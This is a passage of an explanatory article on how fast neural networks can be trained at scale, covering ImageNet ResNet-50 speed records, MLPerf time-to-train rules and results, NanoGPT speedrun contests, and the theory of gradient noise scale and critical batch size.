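Yang You and colleagues list such a pair, with a batch size of 8,192. Training reached 72.7% accuracy in 21 hours on one server with eight P100s, and in one hour on 256 P100s. However, the faster entry has the same hardware and time as Facebook's, so it may not be a separate run.

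Gradient accumulation lets a large-batch run use fewer GPUs for longer without changing the result, but that doesn't show that a small-batch run can be sped up by adding GPUs. With a batch of 256, data parallelism can use at most 256 GPUs, each processing one image, and they would spend much of their time exchanging gradients. To use 256 GPUs efficiently, Facebook had to enlarge the batch, which changed the training updates.

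ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network according to their average and spread over a group of images. In Facebook's setup, the group was the 32 images on one GPU, so the loss for one image depended on which others shared its GPU. Spreading the same total batch over twice as many GPUs, with 16 images each, would have slightly changed the training objective. The team therefore kept 32 images per GPU in every run. Google's later runs avoided the problem by pooling averages across chips.

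A looser standard is that the loss or error follows the same path during training. Facebook's two runs meet this standard after about the first 20 epochs, provided the curves are plotted against epochs rather than steps. The standard is still demanding, because runs with nearly the same final error can fail it. Doubling the learning rate at a batch size of 256 changed the final error only from 23.60% to 23.68%, but it produced a visibly different curve. At batch sizes of 16,384 and above, the curves stayed apart throughout training.

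Equal test accuracy is an even weaker form of equivalence, since two models can both classify 76% of the images correctly but make mistakes on different ones. This also happens when the same run is repeated, because each repeat starts from different random parameters. Nobody would count the five repeats of Facebook's baseline as five different levels of skill, so two models don't need identical parameters to be considered equally capable.

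Models that are equally accurate on ImageNet may still differ on other tasks. People often train on ImageNet to get a network they can adapt, so Facebook's team adapted their models to find and outline objects in photographs from another collection, COCO. They pre-trained five models at each of seven batch sizes and adapted all 35. On a scale of 0 to 100, models from batches of 256 and 8,192 scored 35.9 and 35.8 for locating objects, and both scored 33.9 for outlining them. Models from batches of 16,384, which had already done worse on ImageNet, scored 35.1 and 33.2. For this pair of tasks, models that were equally accurate on ImageNet also did about equally well after being adapted.

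### Whether large batches generalise worse

A model generalises well if it does nearly as well on new data as on its training data. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (He, Xue and colleagues, 2021) cites a warning by Keskar and colleagues that large batches harm generalisation. Keskar and colleagues found drops of up to 5% even for smaller networks. They argued that large-batch training tends to end in sharp minima, where the loss is low but rises steeply if the parameters shift a little. The loss on new data is a slightly different function of the parameters, so parameters at a sharp minimum for the training images may give a noticeably higher loss on new ones.

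If this held generally, a faster run could match a slower one on the training images but learn less that is useful. Premise 2 would then be false, and the training loss would not show it.

Goyal and colleagues responded by examining the training error. Their large-batch runs without warmup had an error 1.2 points above the baseline on new images and about 2.1 points above it on training images. A model that had merely memorised its training set would have a low error on training images and a high error on new ones. With gradual warmup, both errors matched the baseline. They concluded that the problem with large batches is mainly optimisation, at least on ImageNet.

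Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry replied similarly in 2017, arguing that longer training closes the gap. Shallue and colleagues also found no evidence that larger batches degrade performance on new data, and attributed much of the disagreement to differences in tuning and compute budgets between studies.

Tuning matters more with large batches. At a batch size of 256, halving Facebook's learning rate raised the error by 0.32 points and doubling it raised the error by 0.08. At 8,192, the same changes raised it by 0.53 and 0.31. A team is therefore likely to find a gap if it reuses settings from small-batch training, but may not if it searches for new ones.

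The dispute is less settled for the very large batches used in the later records. Two teams that trained with batches above 50,000 images found that label smoothing helped. This technique trains the model to be slightly less certain of the correct category, usually to prevent overfitting, so poor generalisation may have played some part at those sizes, alongside the difficulty of optimisation.

### The record series

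*Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017), from the same year as Facebook's paper, describes a Google team's training run that took under half an hour. The run began on half a pod, or cluster, of Google's TPUs with a batch size of 8,192. After 30 epochs it moved to the full pod and a batch size of 16,384. The remaining 60 epochs took as long as the first 30, just under 15 minutes, so doubling the chips doubled the speed. The accuracy was 76.1%, the same as for a run that stayed on half a pod and took almost 45 minutes.

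*Massively Distributed SGD*, by Mikami, Suganuma and colleagues at Sony (2018), reported a training time of 122 seconds on ABCI, a Japanese cluster. It lists earlier results of 6.6 minutes by Jia and colleagues and 2.2 minutes by Ying and colleagues. *Yet Another Accelerated SGD*, by Yamazaki, Kasagi and colleagues at Fujitsu (2019), then reported 74.7 seconds on the same cluster. According to the Fujitsu team's log, preparation took about six seconds before training began. The model recognised 36% of the test images twelve seconds after the start and 75.08% at the end. The run took 1,440 steps, compared with about 450,000 in the 29-hour run.

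From then on, most records came from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (Kumar, Bittorf and colleagues, 2019) and *Exploring the limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2020) report Google's entries for 2019 and 2020. AIwire's *The Mainstreaming of MLPerf?* (2022) gives times for the v2.0 round from the official spreadsheet. In v3.0, NVIDIA reported a time of 11 seconds from a joint entry with the cloud company CoreWeave.

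| Run | Chips | Batch size | Time | Accuracy | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues, baseline | 8 P100 | 256 | 29 hours | 76.4% | 232 |
| Goyal and colleagues | 256 P100 | 8,192 | 1 hour | 76.3% | 256 |
| You and colleagues | 2,048 Knights Landing | 32,768 | 20 min | 75.4% | 683 |
| Akiba and colleagues | 1,024 P100 | 32,768 | 15 min | 74.9% | 256 |
| Jia and colleagues | 2,048 P40 | 65,536 | 6.6 min | 75.8% | 225 |
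| Ying and colleagues | 1,024 TPU v3 | 32,768 | 2.2 min | 76.3% | 38 |
| Mikami and colleagues | up to 3,456 V100 | 55,296 | 122 s | 75.3% | at most 117 |
| Yamazaki and colleagues | 2,048 V100 | 81,920 | 74.7 s | 75.1% | 42 |
| MLPerf v0.6, Google | 1,024 TPU v3 | 32,768 | 76.9 s | met target | 22 |
| MLPerf v0.7, Google | 4,096 TPU v3 | 65,536 | 28.8 s | target 75.9% | 33 |
| MLPerf v2.0, Google | 4,096 TPU v4 | not stated | 11.5 s | target 75.9% | 13 |
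| MLPerf v3.0, Nvidia and CoreWeave | 3,584 H100 | not stated | 11.0 s | target 75.9% | 11 |

Sony's chip-hours are an upper limit because they are calculated from 3,456 GPUs, the most in use at any time. After epoch 30, the number of images per GPU doubled while the total batch stayed the same, which implies that half the GPUs were no longer in use.

The series ended soon afterwards. For MLPerf v4.0, in 2024, the technology news site Wccftech listed a time of 0.2 minutes on 3,584 H100s, the same as in v3.0 to one decimal place. Its list of tests for the next round, v4.1, did not include ResNet-50.

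### What made the runs faster

Training time fell from 29 hours to 11 seconds, a factor of about 9,500. The number of chips grew only 448-fold, from 8 to 3,584, so other changes must account for much of the speedup. Comparisons in which one thing changed and most others stayed the same help to separate their effects.

Some of the speedup came from better software. The Sony and Fujitsu runs used the same V100 GPUs in the same cluster, but Fujitsu's took 39% less time with 2,048 GPUs than Sony's did with up to 3,456. Fujitsu used a larger batch and reorganised how the GPUs computed and exchanged their results. In Google's 2020 run, Kumar and colleagues raised the number of images processed per second by 35% just by storing the photographs uncompressed, so the TPUs no longer had to wait for the host computers to unpack them.

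Google used 4,096 chips in both MLPerf v0.7 and v2.0, but it moved from third-generation to fourth-generation TPUs, and its training time fell from 28.8 to 11.5 seconds. Kumar and Kasivajhula, in *Cloud TPU v4 records fastest training times on five MLPerf 2.0 benchmarks*, also credit improvements to the compiler and other software. Wang and Selvan (2021), in *Google demonstrates leading performance in latest MLPerf benchmarks*, do the same for the round in between. NVIDIA reported that software alone had raised the H100's speed per chip on ResNet-50 by 8.4% since the company's previous entry.

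**Better optimisers.** A better-tuned optimiser can reach the target in fewer epochs, as well as allow larger batches. In their 2019 paper, Kumar and colleagues kept the 1,024 TPUs and the batch of 32,768 and changed only the details of LARS. This cut training from 72.8 epochs to 64, and from 76.9 seconds to 67.1. MLPerf's rules did not allow the faster version in the main category, so the official entry remained 76.9 seconds.

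Some of the early records gave up accuracy for speed. According to the list by Mikami and colleagues, Ying and colleagues could cut their time from 2.2 to 1.8 minutes with a batch of 65,536, but accuracy fell from 76.3% to 75.2%. Yang You and colleagues went from 20 minutes to 14 by stopping after 64 epochs, which lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 74.9%. The Google run that increased its batch size partway through reached 76.1%; using the larger batch from the start would have taken 22 minutes and reached 75.0%. *Scale out for large minibatch SGD* (2017) reports an Intel-based run that took 28 minutes on 1,536 nodes and reached only 74.6%, even after about 100 epochs.

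MLPerf, by contrast, raised its accuracy target. Fujitsu's team had to reach 74.9% under the first version of the rules, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* lists 75.9% for v0.6. The last records are therefore slightly below Facebook's accuracy but above that of several runs that took minutes.

Google's entries for v0.6 and v0.7 used the same type of TPU. Four times as many chips cut the time by a factor of 2.67, so chip-hours rose by half. Much of that increase came from the larger batch. In their 2020 paper, Kumar and colleagues report that the model needed 88 epochs to reach the target with a batch of about 65,000, but only 44 with a batch of about 4,000. Premise 2 holds here in the sense that the result was equally good, but the faster training took twice the arithmetic.

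The H100 results show how large this overhead becomes. Oracle published v4.0 times for small groups of H100s, which can be compared with the v3.0 record, although the software and teams were different.

| H100 GPUs | Time | Speed-up over 8 GPUs | Chip-hours | Scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.3 min | 1 | 1.8 | 100% |
| 64 | 2.5 min | 5.3 | 2.7 | 67% |
| 3,584 | 11 s | 73 | 10.9 | 16% |

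Oracle described its results across several benchmarks as linear scaling, but for ResNet-50 eight times the GPUs gave a speed-up of only 5.3.

The table also shows that the 9,500-fold speedup has two parts. Eight H100s finished about 130 times faster than eight P100s had in 2017, because of faster chips, better software and probably fewer epochs. Going from 8 to 3,584 H100s made training another 73 times faster but used six times the chip-hours. Most of the extra chip-hours came from going from 64 GPUs to 3,584, which cut the time by a factor of 14 and quadrupled the chip-hours.

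## What MLPerf time-to-train records measure

MLPerf, the benchmark behind the last ResNet-50 records, now mostly times language models. In round v6.0 (June 2026), Microsoft's cloud service Azure reached the target for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 7.07 minutes, and the cloud company CoreWeave reached the target for DeepSeek-V3 in 2.02 minutes. NVIDIA lists both times as records, each set with 8,192 of its Blackwell GPUs. CoreWeave announced its result under the headline *CoreWeave Trains DeepSeek-V3 in Two Minutes*.

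DeepSeek's own pre-training took about 54 days on a quarter as many GPUs, nearly 39,000 times as long as the MLPerf run. Most of that gap exists because the MLPerf test covers a tiny part of the training, and only a small part comes from using more and newer chips.

### The rules

Each MLPerf training test fixes a model, a data set and a quality target, and the score is the time taken to reach that target. *MLPerf Training*, the results page of MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmark, lists the targets. In tests that pre-train language models, the target is a specified loss on text kept out of training.

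Training involves chance, so two runs on the same machine take different amounts of time. Submitters therefore repeat each test, discard the fastest and slowest results and average the rest. In an earlier round, the minimum number of runs ranged from three for the large language model to 40 for a medical imaging test, according to Dell Technologies' *MLPerf training introduction*. With three runs, only the middle one counts. MLCommons estimates that the published times are still uncertain by roughly 2.5% for imaging tests and 5% for others. If a run reaches the target in fewer epochs than the MLCommons reference version would with the same settings, MLCommons adjusts the run's time so that luck gives no advantage.

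Submitters can enter the closed or the open division. Closed entries must use the same model and optimiser as the reference version. David Kanter, the head of MLPerf, describes them in his slides as mathematically equivalent to the reference. Teams may change a few settings, such as the batch size and the number format, but not the number of layers or the order of the data. MLCommons says the open division allows any machine-learning approach that reaches the target quality.

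The rules are stricter for the Llama 3.1 405B test because each run is expensive. MLCommons fixes most of the settings, provides a formula that sets the learning rate from the batch size, and bars teams from searching for better values.

The closed division holds the training result constant so that people can compare machines. A team that halves its time there has a faster or larger system, but its model has learned no more than before. For example, NVIDIA reports that the 405B test took 269 minutes on 512 Hopper GPUs and 121 minutes on 512 of the newer Blackwell GPUs.

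### What the language-model tests train

The ResNet-50 test started from random parameters and ended with a useful image classifier, whereas the 405B test starts from Meta's fully trained model. MLCommons first tried starting from its own checkpoint (a saved state of the model), taken after 32 billion tokens of training, but runs from it varied too much. Meta's checkpoint was stable, but further training on the benchmark's text could not improve it.

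MLCommons therefore replaced Meta's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with the one from Mixtral 8x22B. This reduced the vocabulary from 128,256 tokens to 32,000. A language model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The test keeps the first 32,000 of Meta's rows, but row 5,000, for example, now corresponds to a different word fragment. The model at first reads effectively scrambled text, and the test measures how long it takes to adapt.

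It does not have to adapt very far. The target is a log perplexity of 5.6, at which the model gives the correct next token a typical probability (the geometric mean) of about 1 in 270. The GPT-3 test that this one replaced had a target of 2.69, or about 1 in 15, on text from the same source. The two tests cut text into tokens differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. The model produced by a seven-minute record run is almost certainly much worse at predicting text than the one Meta released.

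The DeepSeek-V3 test also starts from the released model with a different tokenizer. The swap also made the model send far too many tokens to some of its experts and too few to others. In trials, this imbalance lasted for about half of the test, so MLCommons trained the model for 50 steps beforehand, and submitters start from the result. MLCommons describes the benchmark as "only a small slice of the full end-to-end training".

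NVIDIA reports a top speed of 6,338 tokens per second for each GB300, the Blackwell version that CoreWeave used. At that speed, 8,192 GPUs would process 6.3 billion tokens in 2.02 minutes, or about 0.04% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's pre-training. That is roughly 100 steps at the smallest batch size the rules allow, compared with about 235,000 steps in the original run. The true share is probably smaller, since GPUs usually work more slowly in very large clusters.

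At the same speed, the full 14.8 trillion tokens would take 3.3 days. Under favourable assumptions, more and better chips could thus have cut DeepSeek's 54 days by a factor of about 16. Two minutes is shorter than 3.3 days by a further factor of about 2,350 because the benchmark leaves out most of the training.

AMD notes that a smaller test, which trains Llama 3.1 8B, does start from random parameters. It covers only the early part of training, when the loss falls fastest.

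NVIDIA nevertheless concludes from the round that companies can "reliably compress standard multi-month training cycles into a matter of minutes or hours". None of the entries ran a multi-month training cycle. Another NVIDIA post about the round, *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, says that production runs "can span weeks or months across hundreds of thousands of GPUs".

### Strong scaling in the DeepSeek-V3 test

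The tests are more informative about how much time extra chips save on the same job. CoreWeave ran the DeepSeek-V3 test on three cluster sizes, taking 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs, 3.09 on 4,096 and 2.02 on 8,192. Four times the chips made the run 2.7 times as fast, a scaling efficiency of about 69%. The GPU-hours rose from 189 to 276.

In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, a collection of submitters' statements, CoreWeave calls this "near-linear". That fairly describes the first doubling, which gave a speed-up of 1.79, but less so the second, which gave 1.53. CoreWeave's returns diminished, although its own announcement promises customers faster training "without seeing diminishing returns". The first doubling saved 2.45 minutes for an extra 22 GPU-hours, and the second saved 1.07 minutes for an extra 65.

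Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026) also lists times for smaller clusters and for the slightly older GB200. The GPU-hours in the table are calculated from those times.

| GPUs | GB300 time (minutes) | GB300 GPU-hours | GB200 time (minutes) | GB200 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 33.43 | 143 | 49.44 | 211 |
| 512 | 17.52 | 149 | 27.61 | 236 |
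| 2,048 | 5.54 | 189 | 7.84 | 268 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 211 | 4.38 | 299 |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 | 3.34 | 456 |

Increasing the number of GB300s 32-fold, from 256 to 8,192, made training 16.5 times faster, an efficiency of 52%. CoreWeave submitted the three largest GB300 entries but not the smaller ones, so software differences may explain part of the lost efficiency. The last doubling of chips was less efficient on the GB200, where it made training only 1.31 times faster and raised GPU-hours by half.

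The batch rule makes this test demanding. Teams must process at least 15,360 sequences in each step, and MLCommons aimed for a range of 15,000 to 18,000. Within that range, a larger cluster can't save many steps by enlarging the batch, so it has to finish each step sooner. At the minimum batch size, each GPU processes 60 sequences per step in a 256-GPU cluster, but fewer than two in a cluster of 8,192. In Facebook's one-hour ImageNet run, by contrast, the whole speed-up came from taking fewer steps.

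Small models gain less from large clusters. Wccftech lists the Llama 3.1 8B test at 63.5 minutes on eight GB300s and 4.64 minutes on 512. With 64 times the chips, training was 13.7 times faster, or 21% of ideal scaling, and GPU-hours rose from 8.5 to 40. On the larger 405B test, Genkina reported about 90% of ideal scaling in *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*, which covered the 2025 round, where entries ranged from 512 to 8,192 GPUs.

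An efficiency figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many times larger the cluster became, because losses compound as it grows. Cisco, for example, reports 76–80% efficiency when it doubled the number of GPUs in language-model tests. The same loss at a second doubling would lower efficiency to roughly 60%.

Training times can fall between rounds for several reasons at once. CoreWeave cut its time on the 405B test from 27.33 minutes in 2025 to 9.77 minutes in 2026, a factor of 2.8, and its announcement attributes the gain to software rather than to more GPUs. But the 2025 entry, submitted jointly with IBM and NVIDIA, used 2,496 GPUs, according to NVIDIA, and the 2026 entry used 4,096. The extra GPUs alone could account for a factor of up to 1.64, which would leave about 1.7 for better software and the move from the GB200 to the GB300.

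### Weak scaling on Azure

Microsoft's claim for its 405B record sounds much better than CoreWeave's 69%. In *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (2026), azinheidarshenas reports a weak scaling efficiency of 99.8%. The Azure team compared clusters of 7,168 and 8,192 GPUs and gave each GPU the same amount of work in both. A step took 1.2734 seconds on the smaller cluster and 1.2712 seconds on the larger one. (Since the larger cluster was very slightly faster, the usual formula would give just over 100%.)

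This is a good result for the network, because adding a seventh more GPUs did not slow the steps down. But the larger cluster also processed a seventh more data in each step, so it would finish the same job sooner only if the larger batch let the model reach the target in fewer steps. Step times don't measure how many steps the model needs.

At 1.2712 seconds per step, the 7.07-minute record run had time for at most about 330 steps. If the smaller cluster needed the same number of steps, the extra 1,024 GPUs saved less than one second. If the larger batch reduced the steps in full proportion, they saved about a minute. Microsoft writes in its post that the stable step time "directly translates" into faster training, which is true only to the extent that the number of steps falls. Microsoft's comparison also covers a small increase in cluster size, while CoreWeave's covers a fourfold increase.

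### A tenfold reduction on one rack

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) cut its time on the same 405B test without adding any chips, using a single GB300 NVL72, a rack of connected Nvidia GPUs. According to HPE's statement in the MLCommons collection, the time fell from 475 minutes to 158 when it reduced the warmup to 150 steps, and to 50 when it also used a smaller batch. HPE entered the two faster runs in the open division.

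MLCommons took its settings largely from Meta's recipe, which was meant for a far longer run. A warmup, when the learning rate is low, would be a negligible part of a months-long run but can take up much of a short test. The smaller batch helped because the model reached the target after processing less data.

An NVL72 rack contains 72 GPUs, but HPE did not specify in its statement how many it used. Quanta Cloud Technology, another submitter, used only 64 of the 72 for its entries. HPE probably used all 72. Lambda reports that HPE took 11.82 minutes on the Llama 3.1 8B test, close to the 11.59 minutes Lambda took with 72 GPUs. Wccftech lists 12.45 minutes for 64 GPUs. The table assumes HPE used 72. If it used 64, its fastest run took 53 GPU-hours instead of 60.

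| Run of the 405B test | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPE, starting point | 72 GB300 | 475 | 570 |
| HPE, shorter warmup | 72 GB300 | 158 | 190 |
| HPE, shorter warmup and smaller batch | 72 GB300 | 50 | 60 |
| CoreWeave | 4,096 GB300 | 9.77 | 667 |
| Azure | 8,192 GB200 | 7.07 | 965 |

The Azure record used 114 times as many GPUs as HPE's fastest run but was only seven times as fast, so it used 16 times the GPU-hours. Cluster size may not explain all of that increase. Azure's GPUs were an older type, and NVIDIA says the GB300 is up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale. The closed division also did not let Azure choose its own warmup.

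CoreWeave's run is a closer match for HPE's starting point, since both used the GB300. If HPE began with the standard settings, as seems likely, CoreWeave's run was 49 times as fast with 57 times as many chips, and used only 17% more GPU-hours. Adding chips therefore stayed efficient over a wide range on this test. HPE made its own run 9.5 times as fast by changing two settings on one rack, which cut the GPU-hours, and by HPE's account the energy, by about the same factor.

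HPE's result is therefore a different kind of evidence from the ImageNet records, in which more chips shared roughly the same computation. HPE reached the same target with less computation. A reader can't tell from the two times alone, 475 minutes and 50 minutes, whether the speedup came from more chips or less computation.

MLCommons sometimes deliberately rules out training runs that would use less computation. In its own trials, the DeepSeek-V3 test ran efficiently with batches as small as 512 sequences. MLCommons set the minimum at 15,360, partly to match DeepSeek's real training and partly to prevent "hero runs" on tiny batches. That makes sense for a benchmark of large machines, but it means the two-minute record does not estimate the least computation needed to reach the target.

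### Contests on fixed hardware

Training times are a more useful measure of progress when every entrant uses the same machine. The best-known contest of this kind is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants train a small language model on eight H100 GPUs to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as fast as they can. The starting point, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, took 45 minutes.

The research organisation METR (2026) counted 77 successive records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, when the run took 1.43 minutes (86 seconds). Three students in a Yale class reached 81.2 seconds in May, as one of them describes in *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026). BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that in June the company Recursive used its AI research system to lower the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, while Wang (2026) gives the new time as 77.34. The run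 was by then about 35 times as fast as at the start, and because the number of GPUs never changed, the GPU-hours fell by the same factor, from 6 to 0.17.

All speedrun entries use the same chips, which fixes the peak speed in a given number format, so a new record has to come from less compute, better utilisation or faster arithmetic in a shorter format. The Yale students reduced compute by adding an adjustable gate to the model's attention layers, which let them drop 30 steps and saved 0.6 seconds. Another record, which METR credits with a 30% speed-up, came from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for running attention layers efficiently.

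Time on fixed hardware thus measures overall efficiency, which includes both how efficiently a model learns and how well the program uses the machine. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training GPT-2 has become 707 times as fast on fixed hardware since 2019. Part of this speedup comes from faster ways of doing the arithmetic. METR estimates that the number of operations needed has fallen about 1.6- to 1.7-fold per year.

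When two training runs use different hardware, the drop in wall-clock time can understate the saving. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on the original 2019 GPT-2 run, which took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPUs and cost about $43,000. Karpathy can now train a model with a slightly higher score on a set of 22 tests in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. Wall-clock time fell 55-fold, but chip-hours fell about 220-fold because the new run used a quarter as many chips, and the cost fell about 600-fold.

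METR warns that tricks which help a model with 124 million parameters may not help one a thousand times larger. Some do carry over, such as Muon, an optimiser that began in the speedrun and was later used to train large models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

A related contest counts training steps instead of seconds, so hardware speed does not affect the score. Entrants may change only the optimiser and related settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI coding agents worked on the problem for two weeks. They lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a reduction of 2%, using about 14,000 GPU-hours on some 10,000 trial runs. Prime Intellect's later *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compared 18 AI models, and the best result was 2,726 steps, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. An optimiser that needs fewer steps could still take more time overall, because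 the score does not include how long each step takes.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI sponsored a contest that fixed the time as well. The rules, which Mintlify hosts, gave every entrant at most ten minutes on eight H100s and limited the finished model to 16 megabytes. Entrants competed on how well their models predicted text.

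## The batch size beyond which more chips save little time

When contest rules don't fix the hardware, a team can also add chips and enlarge the batch so that the model needs fewer steps. In the ImageNet runs, this worked well only up to about 8,000 or 32,000 images per batch, depending on the optimiser. The same pattern appears in many other kinds of training, and gradient noise explains most of it.

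### How averaging removes noise

Suppose a model has one parameter, and the true gradient, averaged over all possible examples, is 1. The gradients of single examples vary around this value with a standard deviation of 10. If they follow a bell curve, 46% of steps that use one example go the wrong way. Averaging over 100 examples reduces the standard deviation to 1, and only 16% of steps go the wrong way. With 10,000 examples the standard deviation is 0.1, so the estimate is almost always close to 1. A million examples reduce it to 0.01, but this barely improves a step that was already nearly right.

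When batches are small, one step on a larger batch can replace many noisy steps, because most of the movement in those steps cancels out. Once batches are large, any two give almost the same gradient, so doubling the batch size doubles the arithmetic but barely improves the step.

McCandlish and colleagues worked out where the change happens. Their derivation uses the true gradient G and two matrices. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient itself changes as the parameters move. Σ describes how the gradients of single examples scatter around G. If the parameters θ change by −εV, where V is a direction and ε the step size, the loss becomes approximately

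L(θ − εV) ≈ L(θ) − ε·GᵀV + ½ε²·VᵀHV

The middle term is the gain from going downhill, and the last term is the penalty for overshooting. In training, V is the gradient estimated from a batch of B examples. On average it equals G, and its scatter is Σ/B. Averaging over all possible batches gives an expected loss of

L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ε²·(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The noise leaves the gain unchanged, because errors in opposite directions cancel, but it adds to the penalty. The best step size is the one that minimises this expression:

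ε = |G|² ÷ (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

With that step size, the loss falls by ½|G|⁴ ÷ (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B). Dividing top and bottom by GᵀHG puts the result in a simpler form:

ΔL = ΔLₘₐₓ ÷ (1 + Bₙₒᵢₛₑ/B), where Bₙₒᵢₛₑ = tr(HΣ) ÷ GᵀHG

ΔLₘₐₓ is the gain from a step with no noise, and Bₙₒᵢₛₑ is the gradient noise scale. A batch one-tenth the size of the noise scale gives 9% of the maximum gain, a batch equal to the noise scale gives 50%, and a batch ten times the noise scale gives 91%.

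The Hessian of a large network is expensive to work with. If the loss curved equally in every direction, H would cancel and leave the simplified noise scale:

Bₛᵢₘₚₗₑ = tr(Σ) ÷ |G|²

The simplified noise scale is the total variance of the single-example gradients, tr(Σ), divided by the squared length of the true gradient, |G|². In the one-parameter example it is 10² ÷ 1², or 100. McCandlish and colleagues call the assumption of equal curvature unrealistic, but with it, measuring the noise scale takes almost no extra computation. The squared length of a gradient estimated from a batch of size B is on average |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so measurements at two batch sizes are enough to solve for both unknowns. If the average squared length is 5 for batches of 100 and 1.4 for batches of 1,000, then |G|² is 1, tr(Σ) is 400, and the simplified noise scale is 400. A data-parallel run already computes gradients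 at two batch sizes, one on each chip before averaging and one for the whole batch afterwards.

### The trade-off between steps and data

To match the progress of one noise-free step, a run with batch size B needs 1 + Bₙₒᵢₛₑ/B steps, which process B + Bₙₒᵢₛₑ examples. Adding this up over a whole run gives the number of steps S and the number of examples E:

S = Sₘᵢₙ + Eₘᵢₙ/B and E = Eₘᵢₙ + B·Sₘᵢₙ

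Sₘᵢₙ is the number of steps the run would need with unlimited batches, and Eₘᵢₙ is the number of examples it would need with very small ones. Moving each minimum to the left-hand side and multiplying the two equations makes B cancel:

(S/Sₘᵢₙ − 1)(E/Eₘᵢₙ − 1) = 1

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as Eₘᵢₙ/Sₘᵢₙ, which in their theory equals the noise scale averaged over the run. At that batch size, both bracketed terms equal 1, so the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum amount of data.

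Suppose a language model needs at least 100,000 steps and has a critical batch size of 4 million tokens. The minimum amount of data is then 400 billion tokens. For the table, suppose also that the number of chips grows with the batch, communication adds no time, and every step takes one second.

| Batch size (tokens) | Chips | Steps | Tokens processed | Time | Scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
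| 1 million | 1× | 500,000 | 0.5 trillion | 5.8 days | 100% |
| 4 million | 4× | 200,000 | 0.8 trillion | 2.3 days | 63% |
| 16 million | 16× | 125,000 | 2 trillion | 1.4 days | 25% |
| 64 million | 64× | 106,250 | 6.8 trillion | 1.2 days | 7% |

Training on sixteen times as many chips takes a quarter of the time but uses four times the compute. A further fourfold increase in chips saves about five hours and more than triples the compute. The run takes at least 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, however many chips the team adds in this way.

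Very small batches also save little compute for the time they add. With a batch of 250,000 tokens, the run would use 15% less compute than with 1 million but take 3.4 times as long.

### Tests from handwritten digits to Dota 2

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on image recognition, image generation, language modelling and video games. For each task they trained models at many batch sizes and searched for the best learning rate for each. They recorded how many steps and examples the models needed to reach various levels of performance, and fitted the trade-off curve to these measurements. They then compared the critical batch size from the fit with the simplified noise scale, which they measured in a single run.

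| Task | Critical batch size | Simplified noise scale | Noise scale ÷ critical batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 200 images | 900 | 4.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 500 images | 4,000 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 900 images | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet | 15,000 images | 30,000 | 2 |
| Autoencoder (compresses and rebuilds SVHN images) | 40 images | 2 | 0.05 |
| Variational autoencoder (also generates such images) | 200 images | 10 | 0.05 |
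| Billion Word (text) | 100,000 tokens | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Seven Atari games | 400–8,000 frames | 1,000–20,000 | above 1 |
| Dota 2, one against one | 3 million frames | 300,000 | 0.1 |
| Dota 2, five against five | not measured | 24 million | – |

The curve fitted most tasks closely, although some Atari games deviated from it at very small batch sizes.

The noise scale was a rougher guide. McCandlish and colleagues say it predicts the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude, but it was 20 times too small for the two autoencoders and eight times too large for SVHN classification. The full noise scale, which includes the Hessian, came closer on SVHN. Errors this large matter to someone deciding how many chips to buy, but a prediction within a factor of 20 is still informative because the measured critical batch sizes range from 40 to 3 million.

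OpenAI did not test the prediction on the largest task, five-against-five Dota, because it lacked the resources to repeat the training at many batch sizes. The paper therefore gives only a lower bound of 8 million frames, based on the batch size OpenAI's Dota team used.

The critical batch size also grew during training. On ImageNet it started at about 1,000 and averaged 15,000, and on the Billion Word text it started at 700 tokens and averaged 100,000. As the loss falls, the true gradient shrinks while the scatter between examples stays about the same, so the noise scale rises. A run can therefore use more chips late in training than early on. McCandlish and colleagues calculated that the batch should grow with the square root of the noise scale. For SVHN they predicted that this would improve efficiency by only about 4%, though the benefit was larger in some trials.

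In McCandlish and colleagues' experiments with LSTMs, an older type of language model, the noise scale hardly depended on model size when they compared models at the same loss. It depended more on the task. The noise scale for Dota was roughly a thousand times that for Atari, but training a Dota agent took far less than a thousand times as many steps. They suggest that much of the extra compute for more powerful models may therefore be parallelisable. If so, training a model to do something harder would need a much larger cluster but not a proportionally longer run. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two kinds of game on which OpenAI used different learning algorithms.

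### Three regimes in 35 workloads

Shallue and colleagues measured the effect of batch size without assuming a formula. They trained 168,160 models across 35 workloads, each a combination of a model, a data set and a training algorithm. The data sets ranged from 45,000 images to about 26 billion sentences.

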